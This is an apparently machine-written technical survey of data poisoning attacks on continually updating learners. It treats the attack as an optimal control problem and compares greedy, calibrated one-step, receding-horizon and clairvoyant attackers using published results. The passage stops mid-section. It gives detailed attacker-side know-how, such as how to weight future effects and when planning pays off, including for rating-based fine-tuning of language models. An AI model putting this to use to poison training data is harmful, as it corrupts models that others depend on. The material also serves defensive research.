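# How far ahead a data poisoning attacker should plan: from one-step attacks to optimal control

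## How an attacker can plan against a learner that keeps updating

In a data poisoning attack, the attacker adds or alters some of a machine-learning model's training examples so that the trained model behaves in a way that suits the attacker. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, distinguishes poisoning from evasion attacks, which change the inputs to a model in use but not the model itself. The earliest poisoning cases NIST lists are attacks in 2006 on software that wrote detection signatures for computer worms and in 2008 on spam filters.

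Most of the research since then assumes a fixed training set, which the attacker studies and alters once. But many models keep training on new data. A shopping site may update its model daily on its users' behavior, and developers of language models fine-tune them on ratings from the public. An attacker with access to such a stream can watch the model under attack (the learner, from here on) after each update and choose the next alteration accordingly. Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, call an attacker who poisons a dataset once "static" and one who watches and reacts "dynamic".

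An attacker poisoning a fixed dataset usually sees all of it and makes one decision, whereas an attacker poisoning a stream sees only the points that have arrived so far, has to decide again at every step, and cannot go back to change earlier points. Wang and Chaudhuri (2018), in *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning*, point out that changing one example influences every later version of the model, so the same change can be more useful to the attacker at one position in the stream than at another. An attacker who can simulate the learner therefore has to decide how many of those later versions to consider before acting.

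### The update rule and the attacker's costs

Write θₜ for the learner's parameters at time t and zₜ for the data point that arrives then. The learner changes its parameters by a fixed rule f:

θₜ₊₁ = f(θₜ, zₜ)

The usual example is gradient descent, f(θ, z) = θ − η∇ℓ(θ, z), where ℓ is the loss (the learner's error on the point) and η is the step size. A simpler learner, which Bose and colleagues also study, estimates the mean of a stream by θₜ₊₁ = (1 − η)θₜ + ηzₜ. Suppose an attacker raises one point by δ. The next estimate rises by ηδ, and each later update multiplies this displacement by 1 − η. With η = 0.01, the first update moves the estimate by a hundredth of δ, and about half of that displacement remains 69 updates later. The displacements after the first and all later updates add up to δ, so an attacker who considers only the next update counts one per cent of the total.

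Most of this literature uses the threat model from *Online Data Poisoning Attacks* (Zhang, Zhu and Lessard, 2019). The attacker knows the rule f, the learner's current parameters and every point up to the present one, and may also have a sample of data from before the attack. The attacker doesn't know future points or the distribution P that generates them. This is close to what NIST calls a white-box attack, in which the attacker has full knowledge of the system. A black-box attacker has little or no knowledge, and gray-box covers everything in between. White-box assumptions are strong, but NIST defends them as a way to test a system against the worst case. Bose and colleagues go further and place no limits on the attacker's information, because they want an upper bound on the damage that holds even for the best-informed attacker.

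When a point zₜ arrives, the attacker may replace it with another point aₜ, and the learner updates on aₜ. Two costs pull against each other. The perturbation cost is the price of the alteration, often the distance between zₜ and aₜ, and it stands in for effort and for the risk of detection. The target cost measures how far the learner is from where the attacker wants it; the papers call it the "nefarious cost". It can be the distance to a particular set of parameters, or the negative of the distance from a good model if the attacker only wants to do damage. For a backdoor, it can be the learner's loss on a few chosen examples. Their weighted sum is the running cost:

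g(θₜ, zₜ, aₜ) = perturbation cost(zₜ, aₜ) + λ · target cost(θₜ)

Variants differ in what the attacker can change. In *Attacks on Online Learners* (Margiotta, Goldt and Sanguinetti, 2023), the attacker changes only the labels. An action of 0 keeps the true label, an action of 1 replaces it with the attacker's target label, and the penalty grows with the square of the action.

Other models limit the attacker's changes instead of penalizing them. Wang and Chaudhuri let the attacker change at most K examples, by any amount within a bounded set. In Bose and colleagues' model, the attacker controls each arriving point with a fixed probability. *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2026) studies learners that face one task after another and classifies attackers by how the number of poisoned tasks and the size of each alteration grow with the length of the stream. The type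 of limit affects how much an attacker gains from planning ahead. An attacker with a fixed number of changes has to decide when to use them, because each one leaves fewer for later, while an attacker whose turns come by chance can't save them.

The attacker wants a low total over time. Zhang and colleagues add up the running costs with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 and take the expectation over the unknown future data:

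J = E[g₀ + γg₁ + γ²g₂ + …]

The discount factor γ sets how much the attacker cares about future costs, while the planning horizon h is the number of future learner updates the attacker takes into account when choosing an action. At γ = 0.99, a cost 100 steps away counts for 37 per cent of the same cost today. An attacker may care a good deal about step 200 but only have the computing power to plan as far as step 20.

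Discounting is also just one way to score an attack. Wang and Chaudhuri consider an attacker who cares only about the final model, and another who adds up the damage over the whole stream. Bose and colleagues use the long-run average, to which any finite opening phase contributes nothing. Only the steady state in which the attacked learner settles matters, so an attacker can expend a lot of effort at the start without hurting the score.

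### Poisoning as a control problem

*An Optimal Control View of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Zhu, 2018) proposes treating these attacks as control problems. The attacker is the controller, the learner is the system being controlled, and the training data are the control inputs. Poisoning a fixed dataset is then a degenerate control problem with a single time step, in which the one input is the entire training set. If the learner instead updates after each data point, poisoning it is an ordinary discrete-time control problem.

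The view grew out of machine teaching, the study of what training data would bring a learner to a model the teacher already has in mind, preferably with few examples. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (2018) lists training-set poisoning among its applications, with the attacker as the teacher. In *An Optimal Control Approach to Sequential Machine Teaching*, Lessard, Zhang and Zhu (2018) looked for the shortest sequence of examples that takes a least-squares learner to a target. On three problems, a greedy teacher, who always picks the example that brings the learner closest to the target at the next step, needed 219, 241 and 310 examples, while optimal control needed 151, 153 and 259. The teacher could choose examples freely and faced no random data stream, so these figures do not carry over directly to poisoning.

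Zhang and colleagues account for the data stream by formulating the attack as a Markov decision process, the standard model of repeated choice under uncertainty. The process has four parts.

- The state is the pair (θₜ, zₜ): the learner's current parameters and the clean point that has just arrived.
- The action is the altered point aₜ.
- The transition gives the next state. The parameters become f(θₜ, aₜ), and a fresh clean point comes from P.
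- The cost is the running cost g.

The only source of randomness is the next clean point, which the attacker cannot influence. The learner's response to a given input is predictable. The state must contain everything the next update depends on. For plain gradient descent, the parameters are enough, but for an optimiser such as Adam, the state must also include the running averages of past gradients. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state, and the attacker wants to find the policy with the lowest expected total cost.

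### Why a perfect value function would make one step enough

Let V(θ, z) be the lowest expected total cost that any policy can achieve from the state (θ, z) onwards. This is the optimal value function, and it satisfies the Bellman equation:

V(θ, z) = minₐ { g(θ, z, a) + γ · E[V(f(θ, a), z′)] }

Here z′ is the next clean point, and E is the average over its possible values. In words, if the attacker makes the best choice of a, the best achievable total cost from the current state equals the cost of this step plus the discounted best total from the next state.

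An attacker who had V could therefore simulate one update of the learner for each candidate a, look up V at the result, and pick the candidate with the lowest sum. Bertsekas (2024), in *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning*, gives the general result that a policy is optimal if it attains the minimum in every state. Simulating a second step could not improve the choice, because V already accounts for all the later steps. A chess player who could judge positions perfectly would likewise only need to compare the positions one move away.

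The mean estimator shows how much V can matter. Suppose the attacker wants the estimate θ as high as possible, so the target cost is −θ, and raising a point by δ adds δ² to the attacker's cost. A unit added to θ shrinks by the factor 1 − η at each update, and the attacker discounts each step by γ. Starting from the step when it is added, that unit lowers the total discounted target cost by 1 + γ(1 − η) + γ²(1 − η)² + …. With η = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the settings in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the sum is about 50. An attacker who uses V therefore alters each point about fifty times as much as one who counts only the next update's target cost, although both simulate exactly one update.

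In this example, a single number summarizes the entire future, whatever state the learner is in, because the learner and the goal are both linear. In most learners, the lasting effect of a push depends on the current parameters, and V is a complicated function of all of them. Lessard and colleagues note that the continuous-time form of the Bellman equation is often intractable. The main alternative in control theory, Pontryagin's principle, is easier to handle, but it yields only candidate trajectories and doesn't specify what the attacker should do once the learner has drifted off the trajectory. The attacker also doesn't know the distribution P and can't compute the expectation without it.

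A planning horizon is a way around this. Substituting the Bellman equation into itself h times gives

V(sₜ) = min E[gₜ + γgₜ₊₁ + … + γʰ⁻¹gₜ₊ₕ₋₁ + γʰV(sₜ₊ₕ)]

where s is short for the state and the minimum runs over the attacker's choices at each of the h steps. If the attacker now drops the last term, nothing unknown remains except the next few data points, and past data can stand in for those. The further out the cut, the less it usually matters. For the mean estimator, counting the next update alone gives an alteration 2 per cent of the ideal size. Ten updates give 18 per cent, twenty give 33 and a hundred give 87.

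General guarantees are weak. If each running cost lies between 0 and some maximum, and the discount factor γ is 0.99, the costs ignored after 100 steps can still make up as much as 37 per cent of the largest possible discounted total.

A poisoning attacker can also combine a moderate horizon with a rough estimate of the value function V. Bertsekas observes that planning several steps ahead is the same as planning one step ahead with a better value function, which the remaining steps compute during planning. The chess program AlphaZero combines the two by running a long search and applying a trained evaluation to the positions where it ends.

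### From greedy to clairvoyant

The attacks in this literature differ mostly in how they handle the part of the future that V would have covered. The greedy attack minimises only the immediate or next-step cost, and the choice between the two matters. In the general formula of Zhang and colleagues, the target cost refers to the learner before the update. The present action cannot change that cost, so an attacker who minimised only the immediate cost would leave the data alone. For one of their two learners, a clustering algorithm, they write the target cost for the updated model instead. Margiotta and colleagues note that a greedy objective has to include the next training step because an action has no instantaneous effect on the learner. A sensible greedy attacker therefore looks one update ahead. The calibrated one-step attack keeps that horizon but multiplies the next step's target cost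 by a tuned weight to account for everything later.

The receding-horizon attack plans h updates ahead. In Zhang and colleagues' version, the attacker draws a plausible sequence of future points from the data seen so far and searches numerically for the alterations with the lowest discounted cost over those points. The attacker makes only the first alteration, discards the rest of the plan, observes the next real point and plans again. Engineers know the method as model predictive control, and Bertsekas traces it to the 1960s and 1970s, with chemical plants among its early uses. Its weakness is that the attacker has to run the whole search at every step.

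With a learned attack policy, the attacker does that work before the attack. The attacker simulates the learner on past data and uses reinforcement learning to train a neural network that maps the current state to an action. Training minimizes the discounted cost over the entire simulated future, so there is no cut-off at h, but the trained network only approximates the best policy. Zhang and colleagues train theirs once, on 1,000 points from before the attack, and then leave it unchanged.

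The clairvoyant attack plans the furthest ahead. The attacker knows the complete data stream in advance and solves for the best sequence of alterations all at once. This is unrealistic, but it provides a bound, because if the problem is solved exactly, no realistic attacker can do better on the same data. The clairvoyant attacker has both a full-length horizon and a perfect forecast. Even the best possible policy without that forecast would fall somewhat short of the bound, so a gap between a real attack and the clairvoyant one does not by itself prove that the real attack planned too few steps ahead.

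Studies disagree about how much better long planning does than a one-step attack. Zhang and colleagues find that long planning nearly reaches the clairvoyant bound while greedy attacks achieve little, but Margiotta and colleagues find that a one-step attack with the right weight also comes close to that bound.

### Horizon, unroll depth and adaptivity

"Looking far ahead" can mean several things, and papers do not always distinguish them. The planning horizon applies to an attacker who makes repeated decisions. Unroll depth is the number of training steps through which an attacker traces the effect of a change to the data, whether or not the attacker makes a new decision at each step. Adaptivity is the attacker's ability to react to what the learner actually does.

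*Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) describes a poisoning attack with the maximum unroll depth and no adaptivity. The attacker computes the metagradient, which is the derivative of the trained model's performance with respect to the training setup, here the data, by working backwards through the whole training run, which can have thousands of steps. The attacker then uses the metagradient to produce one altered dataset, fixed before the learner trains on it. In Zhu's terms, this is still control with a single time step.

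The greedy attacker on a stream is nearly the reverse case. It traces each alteration through only one update, but it sees the learner's true state before every choice. Margiotta and colleagues also test a constant attack, which applies the same action at every step. They choose that action by simulating the long run, but the attack does not adjust to what happens afterward.

| Attack | Future updates taken into account | Unroll depth | Reacts to the learner? |
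|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Calibrated one-step | 1, plus a weight for the rest | 1 | Yes |
| Receding-horizon | h | h | Yes |
| Learned policy | The whole discounted future, during training | None needed | Yes |
| Constant | A long simulated run | A long simulated run | No |
| Clairvoyant | All | All | No need: nothing is unforeseen |
| Metagradient, fixed dataset | All, in a single decision | All | No |

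Wang and Chaudhuri call one of their attacks greedy because it repeatedly alters whichever example has the largest gradient. Each gradient is computed through all the relevant later updates, so the attack chooses positions in the stream greedily but still plans ahead in time. "Adaptive" also has a second meaning. NIST uses it for attacks that take account of the defences in place, which an attacker can do while poisoning a dataset once and never looking at the learner again.

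Bose and colleagues cite earlier findings that dynamic attackers can be much stronger than static ones. Those findings are evidence that adapting to the learner can help, but they don't show how many steps ahead a dynamic attacker should plan. The experiments of Zhang and colleagues address that question more directly, because their greedy and planning attackers both see the learner's current state at every step.

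## The case for planning many steps ahead

A learner with a small step size barely moves in response to any single data point, so an attacker must make many large alterations to bring it much closer to the target. Each alteration adds a penalty to the attacker's objective. An attacker who considers only the next update will never make these alterations, because the progress from one update is too small to justify the penalty. The argument for planning further ahead is that later progress outweighs the penalties.

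Take a cluster center that moves one hundredth of the way towards each arriving point. The clean points average 1, the center starts at 2, and the attacker wants it at 3. At each step the attacker pays the square of the alteration, plus ten times the squared distance between the updated center and 3. Later steps count less, by a factor of 0.99 each. If we ignore the random scatter of the points, the costs are:

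| | No attack | Greedy attack | Optimal plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the first alteration | 0 | 0.10 | 2.99 |
| Cost of the first step | 10.2 | 10.2 | 18.5 |
| Where the center settles | 1.00 | 1.18 | 2.67 |
| Cost per step once settled | 40.0 | 33.1 | 3.9 |
| Total discounted cost | 2,340 | 2,105 | 696 |

The planner's first step costs nearly twice as much as the greedy attacker's. After that, the planner's costs fall as the center approaches 3, while the greedy attacker's costs rise because the clean data pull the center back towards 1. From about the fourteenth step onwards, the planner's cost per step is also lower. The greedy attacker's alteration of 0.10 does minimize the cost of the first step, as intended, and lowers it by about a hundredth of a unit compared with leaving the data alone.

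### Planning against one sampled future

For most learners there is no formula for the optimal plan, and the attacker doesn't know which data will arrive. Zhang and colleagues replace the full problem with a finite one, which the attacker solves again at every time t:

minimize g(θₜ, zₜ, aₜ) + γg(θₜ₊₁, zₜ₊₁, aₜ₊₁) + … + γʰ⁻¹g(θₜ₊ₕ₋₁, zₜ₊ₕ₋₁, aₜ₊ₕ₋₁)

The attacker chooses the h altered points aₜ to aₜ₊ₕ₋₁, and the learner's update rule produces each set of parameters from the previous one. This is the receding-horizon attack described earlier, so the attacker uses a random sample of past data in place of the future clean points and makes only the first alteration before planning again.

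Optimization researchers call such a problem a nonlinear program, because the parameters depend nonlinearly on the alterations. With 30 features per data point and h = 80, the solver must compute 2,400 numbers for a single decision.

The attacker treats the sampled future as certain and plans a fixed list of alterations instead of a rule for reacting to whatever arrives. Replanning makes up for much of this, because the attacker carries out only the first alteration on each list, and that one responds to a real point and the learner's real parameters. Zhang and colleagues also prove a bound on what the attacker loses by not knowing the true data distribution. The solver also searches locally, so it can stop at a plan that no small change improves, even if a very different plan would have a lower cost. The clairvoyant attack uses the same kind of solver, so in practice its cost is a very good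 estimate of the lower bound but not a guaranteed bound.

### Planned and greedy attacks in experiments

Zhang and colleagues first tested the planner on artificial data drawn from two overlapping bell curves centered at −1 and +1. The learner was online soft k-means, a clustering method that moves its centers slightly towards each new point, the nearer center more than the other. The two centers started at −2 and +2. Clean data would pull them inwards, but the attacker wanted to move them out to −3 and +3. The learning rate was 0.01, the discount factor was 0.99 and the run lasted 500 steps.

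| Attack | Total discounted cost |
|---|---|
| None | 3,643 |
| Greedy | 3,372 |
| Learned policy | 1,267 |
| Planned | 1,265 |
| Clairvoyant | 1,256 |

The greedy attack achieved 11 per cent of the clairvoyant attack's saving, and the planned attack achieved more than 99 per cent. The greedy attack altered each point only slightly and never got the centers near their targets. The planned attack made large alterations early to drive the centers outwards, then smaller ones to hold them there. The pattern was the same in the single-center calculation, where the greedy attack achieves 14 per cent of the possible saving.

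All five totals come from one data stream, so the gap of 2 between the planner and the learned policy is not evidence that either is better. The horizon is also uncertain, because the paper's text gives h = 100 and its figure legend gives h = 80. The difference probably matters little. For the mean estimator discussed earlier, which has the same learning rate and discount factor, 80 updates account for 80 per cent of an alteration's lasting value and 100 updates for 87 per cent.

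The other ten tests used real data. Five were on logistic regression, which sorts points into two classes, and five were on k-means. The datasets included banknote measurements, breast cancer records, sonar readings and images of handwritten 1s and 7s. Zhang and colleagues drew the learner's starting parameters and the attacker's target at random, and ran each attack for 300 steps. They set the planner's horizon so that making all 300 decisions took no longer than training the learned policy.

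This budget allowed h = 80 in seven of the tests, and the planner matched the clairvoyant attack in all seven. It allowed only h = 20 in the other three, which all used logistic regression (on the sonar data, the handwritten digits and a set of fetal heart recordings). In those three, the planner performed between the greedy and clairvoyant attacks, and the learned policy did better than the planner.

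Zhang and colleagues did not run any dataset at both horizons, so the experiments don't directly show how much the extra 60 steps helped. The three hard cases could have been hard for other reasons, but the short horizon is the most likely explanation. The planner with h = 80 had no more information about future data than the planner with h = 20, yet it kept up with the clairvoyant attack, so not knowing the data can't have hurt it much. The mean estimator also supports this explanation, since 20 updates cover only a third of an alteration's lasting value.

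Zhang and colleagues recommend planning when the problem is of moderate size and the learner updates rarely, for example once a day. They recommend the learned policy for large problems and frequent updates.

### The greedy baseline

These results make one-step attacks look hopeless, but the greedy attacker in them has a serious handicap. For logistic regression, the paper prints this running cost:

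g = ‖x′ₜ − xₜ‖² − λ cos(θₜ, θ†)

Here xₜ is the clean feature vector, x′ₜ is the altered one and θ† is the attacker's target. The second term lowers the cost when the learner's parameters point in the same direction as the target. But it uses θₜ, the parameters before the update, which the current alteration can't change. A greedy attacker, who minimizes only the current step's cost, will therefore leave the data unchanged.

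The 2019 preprint and the version published in 2020 both give the cost this way and define the greedy attack as the one that minimizes the current step's running cost. Yet according to the published version, the greedy attack did slightly better than no attack on all ten datasets, which the printed formula rules out for the five logistic-regression tests. The code may have used the updated parameters, or the claim may be imprecise. If the formula is right, the greedy attacker in those five tests had no foresight, so the tests don't show how an attacker with one step of foresight would do.

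The clustering cost doesn't have this problem. It measures the distance from the target to f(θ, a), the centers after the update, so the greedy attacker in the artificial experiment and in the five k-means tests did take the next update into account. Those six comparisons are still valid, but they compare an attacker who counts the whole future with one who counts only the next step, without giving it extra weight. In the single-center calculation, an alteration's total effect on future target costs is about fifty times its effect on the next one. If a one-step attacker multiplied the target cost by fifty, the center would settle at 2.67, the same place as under the optimal plan. Margiotta and colleagues study this calibrated one-step attack.

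So Zhang and colleagues show that an attacker does much worse by ignoring the future, but not that the attacker has to simulate it step by step, because they never tried a one-step attack with a better weight. This objection doesn't affect the planner's own results, which come within one per cent of the clairvoyant cost in the artificial experiment.

### Steering a least-squares learner

Better evidence for planning comes from a problem in which no weight could rescue the greedy attacker. Lessard and colleagues studied a learner that fits a straight-line relationship by gradient descent on the squared error:

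w ← w − η(wᵀx − y)x

The controller, whether teacher or attacker, can feed the learner any example (x, y) as long as x has length at most 1 and y lies between −1 and 1. The controller aims to bring w to a target w* in as few steps as possible. There is no penalty for altering examples, so the greedy controller picks the example that brings w closest to w* at the next step. Multiplying that distance by any positive number doesn't change the choice.

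The greedy method came from Liu, Dai and colleagues (2017), in *Iterative Machine Teaching*, who had good reasons for it. They expanded the squared distance to the target after one update:

‖wₜ₊₁ − w*‖² = ‖wₜ − w*‖² + η²T₁ − 2ηT₂

T₁, which Liu and colleagues call the difficulty of the example, is the squared size of the gradient. T₂, which they call its usefulness, measures how well the gradient lines up with the gap between w and w*. A greedy teacher looks for examples that are easy and useful. Liu and colleagues proved that, if the teacher can construct suitable examples, the number needed to get within ε of the target grows only with log(1/ε).

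That guarantee sits oddly with what Lessard and colleagues found. In their hardest series of tasks, they kept the learning rate at 0.01 and made the starting and target parameters larger and larger:

| Scale of the task | Optimal control | Straight line | Greedy | Greedy ÷ optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 148 | 161 | 233 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 221 | 330 | 721 | 3.3 |
| 4 | 292 | 867 | 2,667 | 9.1 |
| 8 | 346 | 2,849 | 10,581 | 30.6 |

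The straight-line method moves w directly towards the target as far as the limits allow. It often makes less progress per step than the greedy method, but it needed far fewer steps.

The limit on y explains most of the conflict. Liu and colleagues let the teacher of a regression learner use any label, so the teacher needs only one example. It chooses x along the direction from w to w* and a label extreme enough for one update to reach w*. When the label must stay between −1 and 1, the controller needs many steps, and the path w takes to w* begins to matter.

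Lessard and colleagues explain why the greedy method struggles by looking at what they call the one-step reachable set, which contains all the parameters the learner could have after one update. For most values of w, this set extends far from w in some directions but only a short way in another.

This follows from the update rule, in which the learner corrects itself in proportion to its error, wᵀx − y. If w is long, the learner predicts large values, and a label far below the prediction produces a large error that shortens w quickly. To lengthen w, the controller needs a label above the prediction. The label can't exceed 1, so the prediction must be below 1, which allows only a small x in the direction of w and a small error. When w points at the target and has length r (at least one half), the largest outward step is η/(4r). At r = 8 and η = 0.01, that is 0.0003.

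The greedy controller begins with large steps that quickly reduce the distance to the target but also shorten w, leaving it on the line between the origin and the target. From there, the controller can only move w outwards in tiny steps. The optimal sequence instead turns w towards the target's direction without letting it get too short.

The published description of these tasks seems to contain an error. It lists the hardest task as moving w from (0, 8) to (16, 0), which would double the length of w. Under the stated limits, each example can raise the squared length of w by at most about 0.005, so this would take at least 38,000 steps, but the paper reports 346. The figures do fit the reverse task, in which w shrinks from length 16 to length 8, so the table most likely has the start and target swapped. The comparison between the methods still holds if they all solved the same task.

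#### What the optimal controller does differently

To characterize the best sequence, Lessard and colleagues used Pontryagin's principle on a version of the learner that moves continuously in time. The principle introduces a second vector, p, with as many components as w. It records how much the remaining time would change if w shifted slightly in each direction. Along an optimal route:

- w follows the learner's rule from the start to the target;
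- p follows a differential equation of its own, which depends on the examples;
- at every moment, the example (x, y) makes (y − wᵀx)(pᵀx) as small as the limits allow;
- that smallest value is always −1.

The expression in the third condition is the rate at which the learner's movement changes the remaining time. Under the fourth condition, the remaining time falls by one second per second along the best route.

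For small learning rates, the greedy controller minimizes almost the same expression as the optimal controller, but with w − w* in place of p, the only term that requires planning to find. Both choose each example in the same way, except that the greedy controller measures progress along the straight line to the target, while the optimal controller measures it along a direction that reflects how the learner will respond later.

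The conditions also simplify the search. The controller can always keep y at its maximum, and there is always an optimal route that stays within a two-dimensional plane, however many parameters the learner has. Even so, the computing time grows quickly. Lessard and colleagues guess a number of steps, ask a solver whether any permitted sequence of that length reaches the target, and narrow down the smallest number that works. They timed this on an ordinary laptop for three tasks:

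| Learning rate | Steps in the sequence | Solver time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 3 to 6 | about 0.01 seconds |
| 0.02 | 75 to 128 | 0.1 to 0.6 seconds |
| 0.001 | 1,499 to 2,570 | 53 to 310 seconds |

Between the last two rows, the sequences become 20 times as long and the solver takes more than 400 times as long. This is a problem for an attacker, because planning ahead should help most against a slow learner. Solving the continuous version took only two to four seconds at any learning rate, but turning its smooth solution into a list of separate examples is not straightforward.

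This is a very simple learner. Zhu, who proposed the control view of these attacks, warned that it does not by itself supply efficient solutions, because the learners of interest usually respond in complicated and highly nonlinear ways. One alternative is to do the planning in advance. *Iterative Teaching by Data Hallucination* (2022) trains a neural network to act as the teacher, and computes each training signal by tracing v updates of the learner. Setting v = 1 gives the greedy objective, which the paper calls "inevitably sub-optimal". That description is fair for the tasks with limited labels, but it is too strong in general, because a greedy teacher with unlimited labels can reach the target of a least-squares learner in one step.

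### When greedy attacks do worse than nothing

A greedy attacker can also do worse than if it had done nothing. Chen and Zhu (2019), in *Optimal Attack against Autoregressive Models by Manipulating the Environment*, studied an attack on a forecaster, a model that predicts the next value of a series from the last few. The forecaster doesn't learn during the attack, so this isn't data poisoning in the sense used so far. The attacker changes the real quantity that the forecaster observes, and the changes affect later values of that quantity. But the decision has the same structure, because each action affects future states and the attacker's objective penalizes both the size of its actions and missing its target.

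If the series evolves linearly and both costs are quadratic, the attacker can compute the optimal value function exactly. Control engineers call this a linear-quadratic regulator. The calculation starts at the final step, where there are no costs left to come, and works backwards. At every step the value function turns out to be a quadratic function of the state, so the best action is a linear function of the state. Random noise adds a constant to the expected cost and doesn't change the best action. The attacker therefore needs neither a cut-off horizon nor a sampled future. (The optimal plan for the single cluster center is a problem of this kind too.)

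In one of Chen and Zhu's experiments, the series swung back and forth around zero, and the attacker wanted the forecasts to swing half as far. Unlike the logistic-regression baseline, their greedy attacker counted the effect of its action on the next state and on the forecast made from it. Over 50 trials of 15 steps, the quantity the attacker tried to minimize averaged 133.9 with no attack, 11.5 with the optimal attack and 1,492 with the greedy attack.

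The forecaster's coefficients, 0.41 for the newest value and −0.29 and −0.68 for the two before it, explain what went wrong. To correct a forecast fully, the attacker has to shift the newest value by more than twice the forecast's error. The shifted value then enters the next forecast with a coefficient of −0.29 and the one after that with −0.68, so the attacker faces a larger error and makes a larger shift. With the cost weights that Chen and Zhu used, the swings grow by roughly a fifth at every step. The optimal attacker accounts for these later effects when it chooses each shift.

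A smaller weight on forecast errors would have made the greedy attacker more cautious. With a weight of zero, it would do nothing and end with an objective value of 133.9, so the best weight must do at least that well. Chen and Zhu didn't search for that weight, so their experiment doesn't show how close to 11.5 a well-tuned one-step attack could get.

Their other comparison, which went very differently, used a published model of quarterly growth in US gross national product. The model follows different equations depending on whether growth is positive and whether it is rising. The attacker tried to steer all forecasts of the tenth quarter towards one per cent growth. Because the model is nonlinear, the planner looked five steps ahead and replanned each quarter. Over 50 trials, the average cost was 6.87 × 10⁻⁴ with no attack, 3.03 × 10⁻⁴ for the planner and 3.23 × 10⁻⁴ for the greedy attacker.

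The planner's advantage was statistically clear, but the greedy attack still achieved 95 per cent of the planner's saving. A likely reason is that the attacker's pushes fade quickly in this model. While growth is positive, only about 44 per cent of a push carries over into the next quarter, and less than a tenth remains after three quarters. The clustering learner, by contrast, keeps about 99 per cent of a displacement from one step to the next, so an attacker who looks only one step ahead misses nearly all of the displacement's effect.

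## The case for looking one step ahead with the right weight on the future

The calibrated one-step attack makes up for its short horizon by putting a larger weight on the next step's target cost. The greedy attack that performed poorly for Zhang and colleagues lacked this adjustment. Margiotta and colleagues worked out the right weight for a simple learner and compared the attack with others that plan further ahead.

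### Teacher, student and attacker

The analysis uses a teacher-student model, a standard tool in the statistical physics of learning. The teacher is a fixed function that gives the correct label for every input. The student learns by updating on a stream of batches labeled by the teacher. The attacker alters these labels before they reach the student, to make it reproduce a different function, the target.

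For each batch, the attacker picks a number a and replaces every label with a mixture:

altered label = (1 − a) · teacher's label + a · target's label

If the teacher's label is 1 and the target's is −1, then a = 0.25 gives a label of 0.5.

The perturbation cost is Ca², where C sets how expensive it is to act. The target cost is the average squared difference between the student's outputs and the target's. It helps to measure both in units of the target cost of a student that has learned from clean data. Doing nothing then costs 1 per step in the long run, and replacing the labels completely costs C per step. (C does the same job as 1/λ in the earlier formula for the running cost.)

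Before each update, the one-step attacker chooses the a that minimizes

Ca² + W · (expected target cost after the update)

W is the future weight, and setting W = 1 gives the ordinary greedy attack. There is no formula for W for most learners, so the attacker simulates long attacks on past data with different values of W and keeps the value with the lowest cost. The attacker still looks far ahead, but does it before the attack begins and uses the result only to choose W.

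### Where a linear learner settles

The simplest student is linear. For an input x with D features, its output is w·x/√D, where w is the list of its parameters. Suppose that the features are independent with unit variance and that the batches are so large that random differences between them average out. Let s be the fraction of the way the student has moved from the teacher (s = 0) to the target (s = 1). The best long-run attack then follows in a few steps:

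1. A linear student that trains on mixed labels moves towards the same mixture of teacher and target, which is the point s = a.
2. With learning rate η, each update closes a fraction η/D of the remaining distance, so s becomes (1 − η/D)s + (η/D)a.
3. If the attacker keeps a constant, the student settles at s = a.
4. The target cost is (1 − s)², so the long-run cost per step is Ca² + (1 − a)².
5. This is lowest when Ca = 1 − a, which gives a = 1/(1 + C).

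An attacker can't do better by varying a over time. In the long run the average of s equals the average of a, and since both costs are squares, any fluctuation around those averages increases the costs. So no planning horizon gives a better steady state than 1/(1 + C).

The learning rate doesn't appear in this result. If the attacker chooses *a* well, a slower learner reaches the same steady state but takes longer to get there.

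The student's position changes smoothly with C, but its accuracy can jump. Suppose the student classifies inputs by the sign of its output, and the target always gives the opposite label from the teacher. At position s, the student's parameters are 1 − 2s times the teacher's. When s is below one half, the outputs are too small but have the right sign, so every classification is correct; above one half, the sign flips and every classification is wrong. The steady state reaches one half at C = 1, so accuracy falls from 100 per cent to zero as C drops below 1, a discontinuous transition that Margiotta and colleagues prove.

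Accuracy gives almost no warning of the sudden jump. At C = 1.1 the student has moved 48 per cent of the way to the target, and its outputs have shrunk to about 5 per cent of their correct size, but it still classifies everything correctly. The jump depends on the target being the exact opposite of the teacher, which makes the student's parameters pass through zero on the way. If the target disagrees with the teacher on only some inputs, the parameters turn gradually from one direction to the other, and accuracy falls gradually too.

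### Why the weight is D divided by the learning rate

A one-step attacker considers how a small increase in a changes the student's position after the next update. The position changes by only η/D times as much, so the attacker's best choice satisfies

Ca = W · (η/D) · (1 − s)

where s is the position after the update. The best steady state satisfies Ca = 1 − s. The two conditions agree if W = D/η. With that weight, an attacker who simulates a single update brings the student to the same steady state as one who plans over the whole future.

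D/η is the learner's timescale, roughly the number of updates it needs to close 63 per cent of a gap. As with the mean estimator, it is also the ratio of an alteration's total effect to its first effect. If η/D is 0.01, the weight is 100. The mean estimator had the same rate, but its weight was about 50 because its attacker also discounted later steps.

The formula for the steady state also shows how accurately the attacker has to set the weight. At C = 1:

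| Future weight, as a multiple of D/η | Where the student settles | Long-run cost per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.98 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.83 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.83 |

The top row shows the ordinary greedy attack on a learner with η/D = 0.01, which reduces the cost by only 2 per cent compared with doing nothing. A weight off by a factor of two raises the cost by 11 per cent, so rough tuning is enough here. Too high a weight is as bad as one too low by the same factor, because the attacker then adds to the cost by making alterations that bring little further progress.

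The one-step attacker matches the best plan exactly only once the student has settled. Before that, D/η is somewhat too high, because it is calculated as if the student's current distance from the target were permanent, when the attack is about to reduce it. At C = 1, a one-step attacker facing a clean student starts at a ≈ 1, while the best long-run plan starts at a ≈ 0.7. The error adds little to the attacker's cost in this model. If the learner is slow, the one-step attacker's cost during the approach is about 4 per cent higher than the best planner's, counting only cost above the steady-state level.

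### Why small batches help the attacker

Batches in a real stream are finite, so they differ from one another. Margiotta and colleagues find that, with batches of P examples, the one-step attack with W = D/η brings a linear student on average to

s = 1 / (CP/(P + 2) + 1)

For very large P this returns to 1/(1 + C). At C = 1, the steady states and their costs for a slow learner are:

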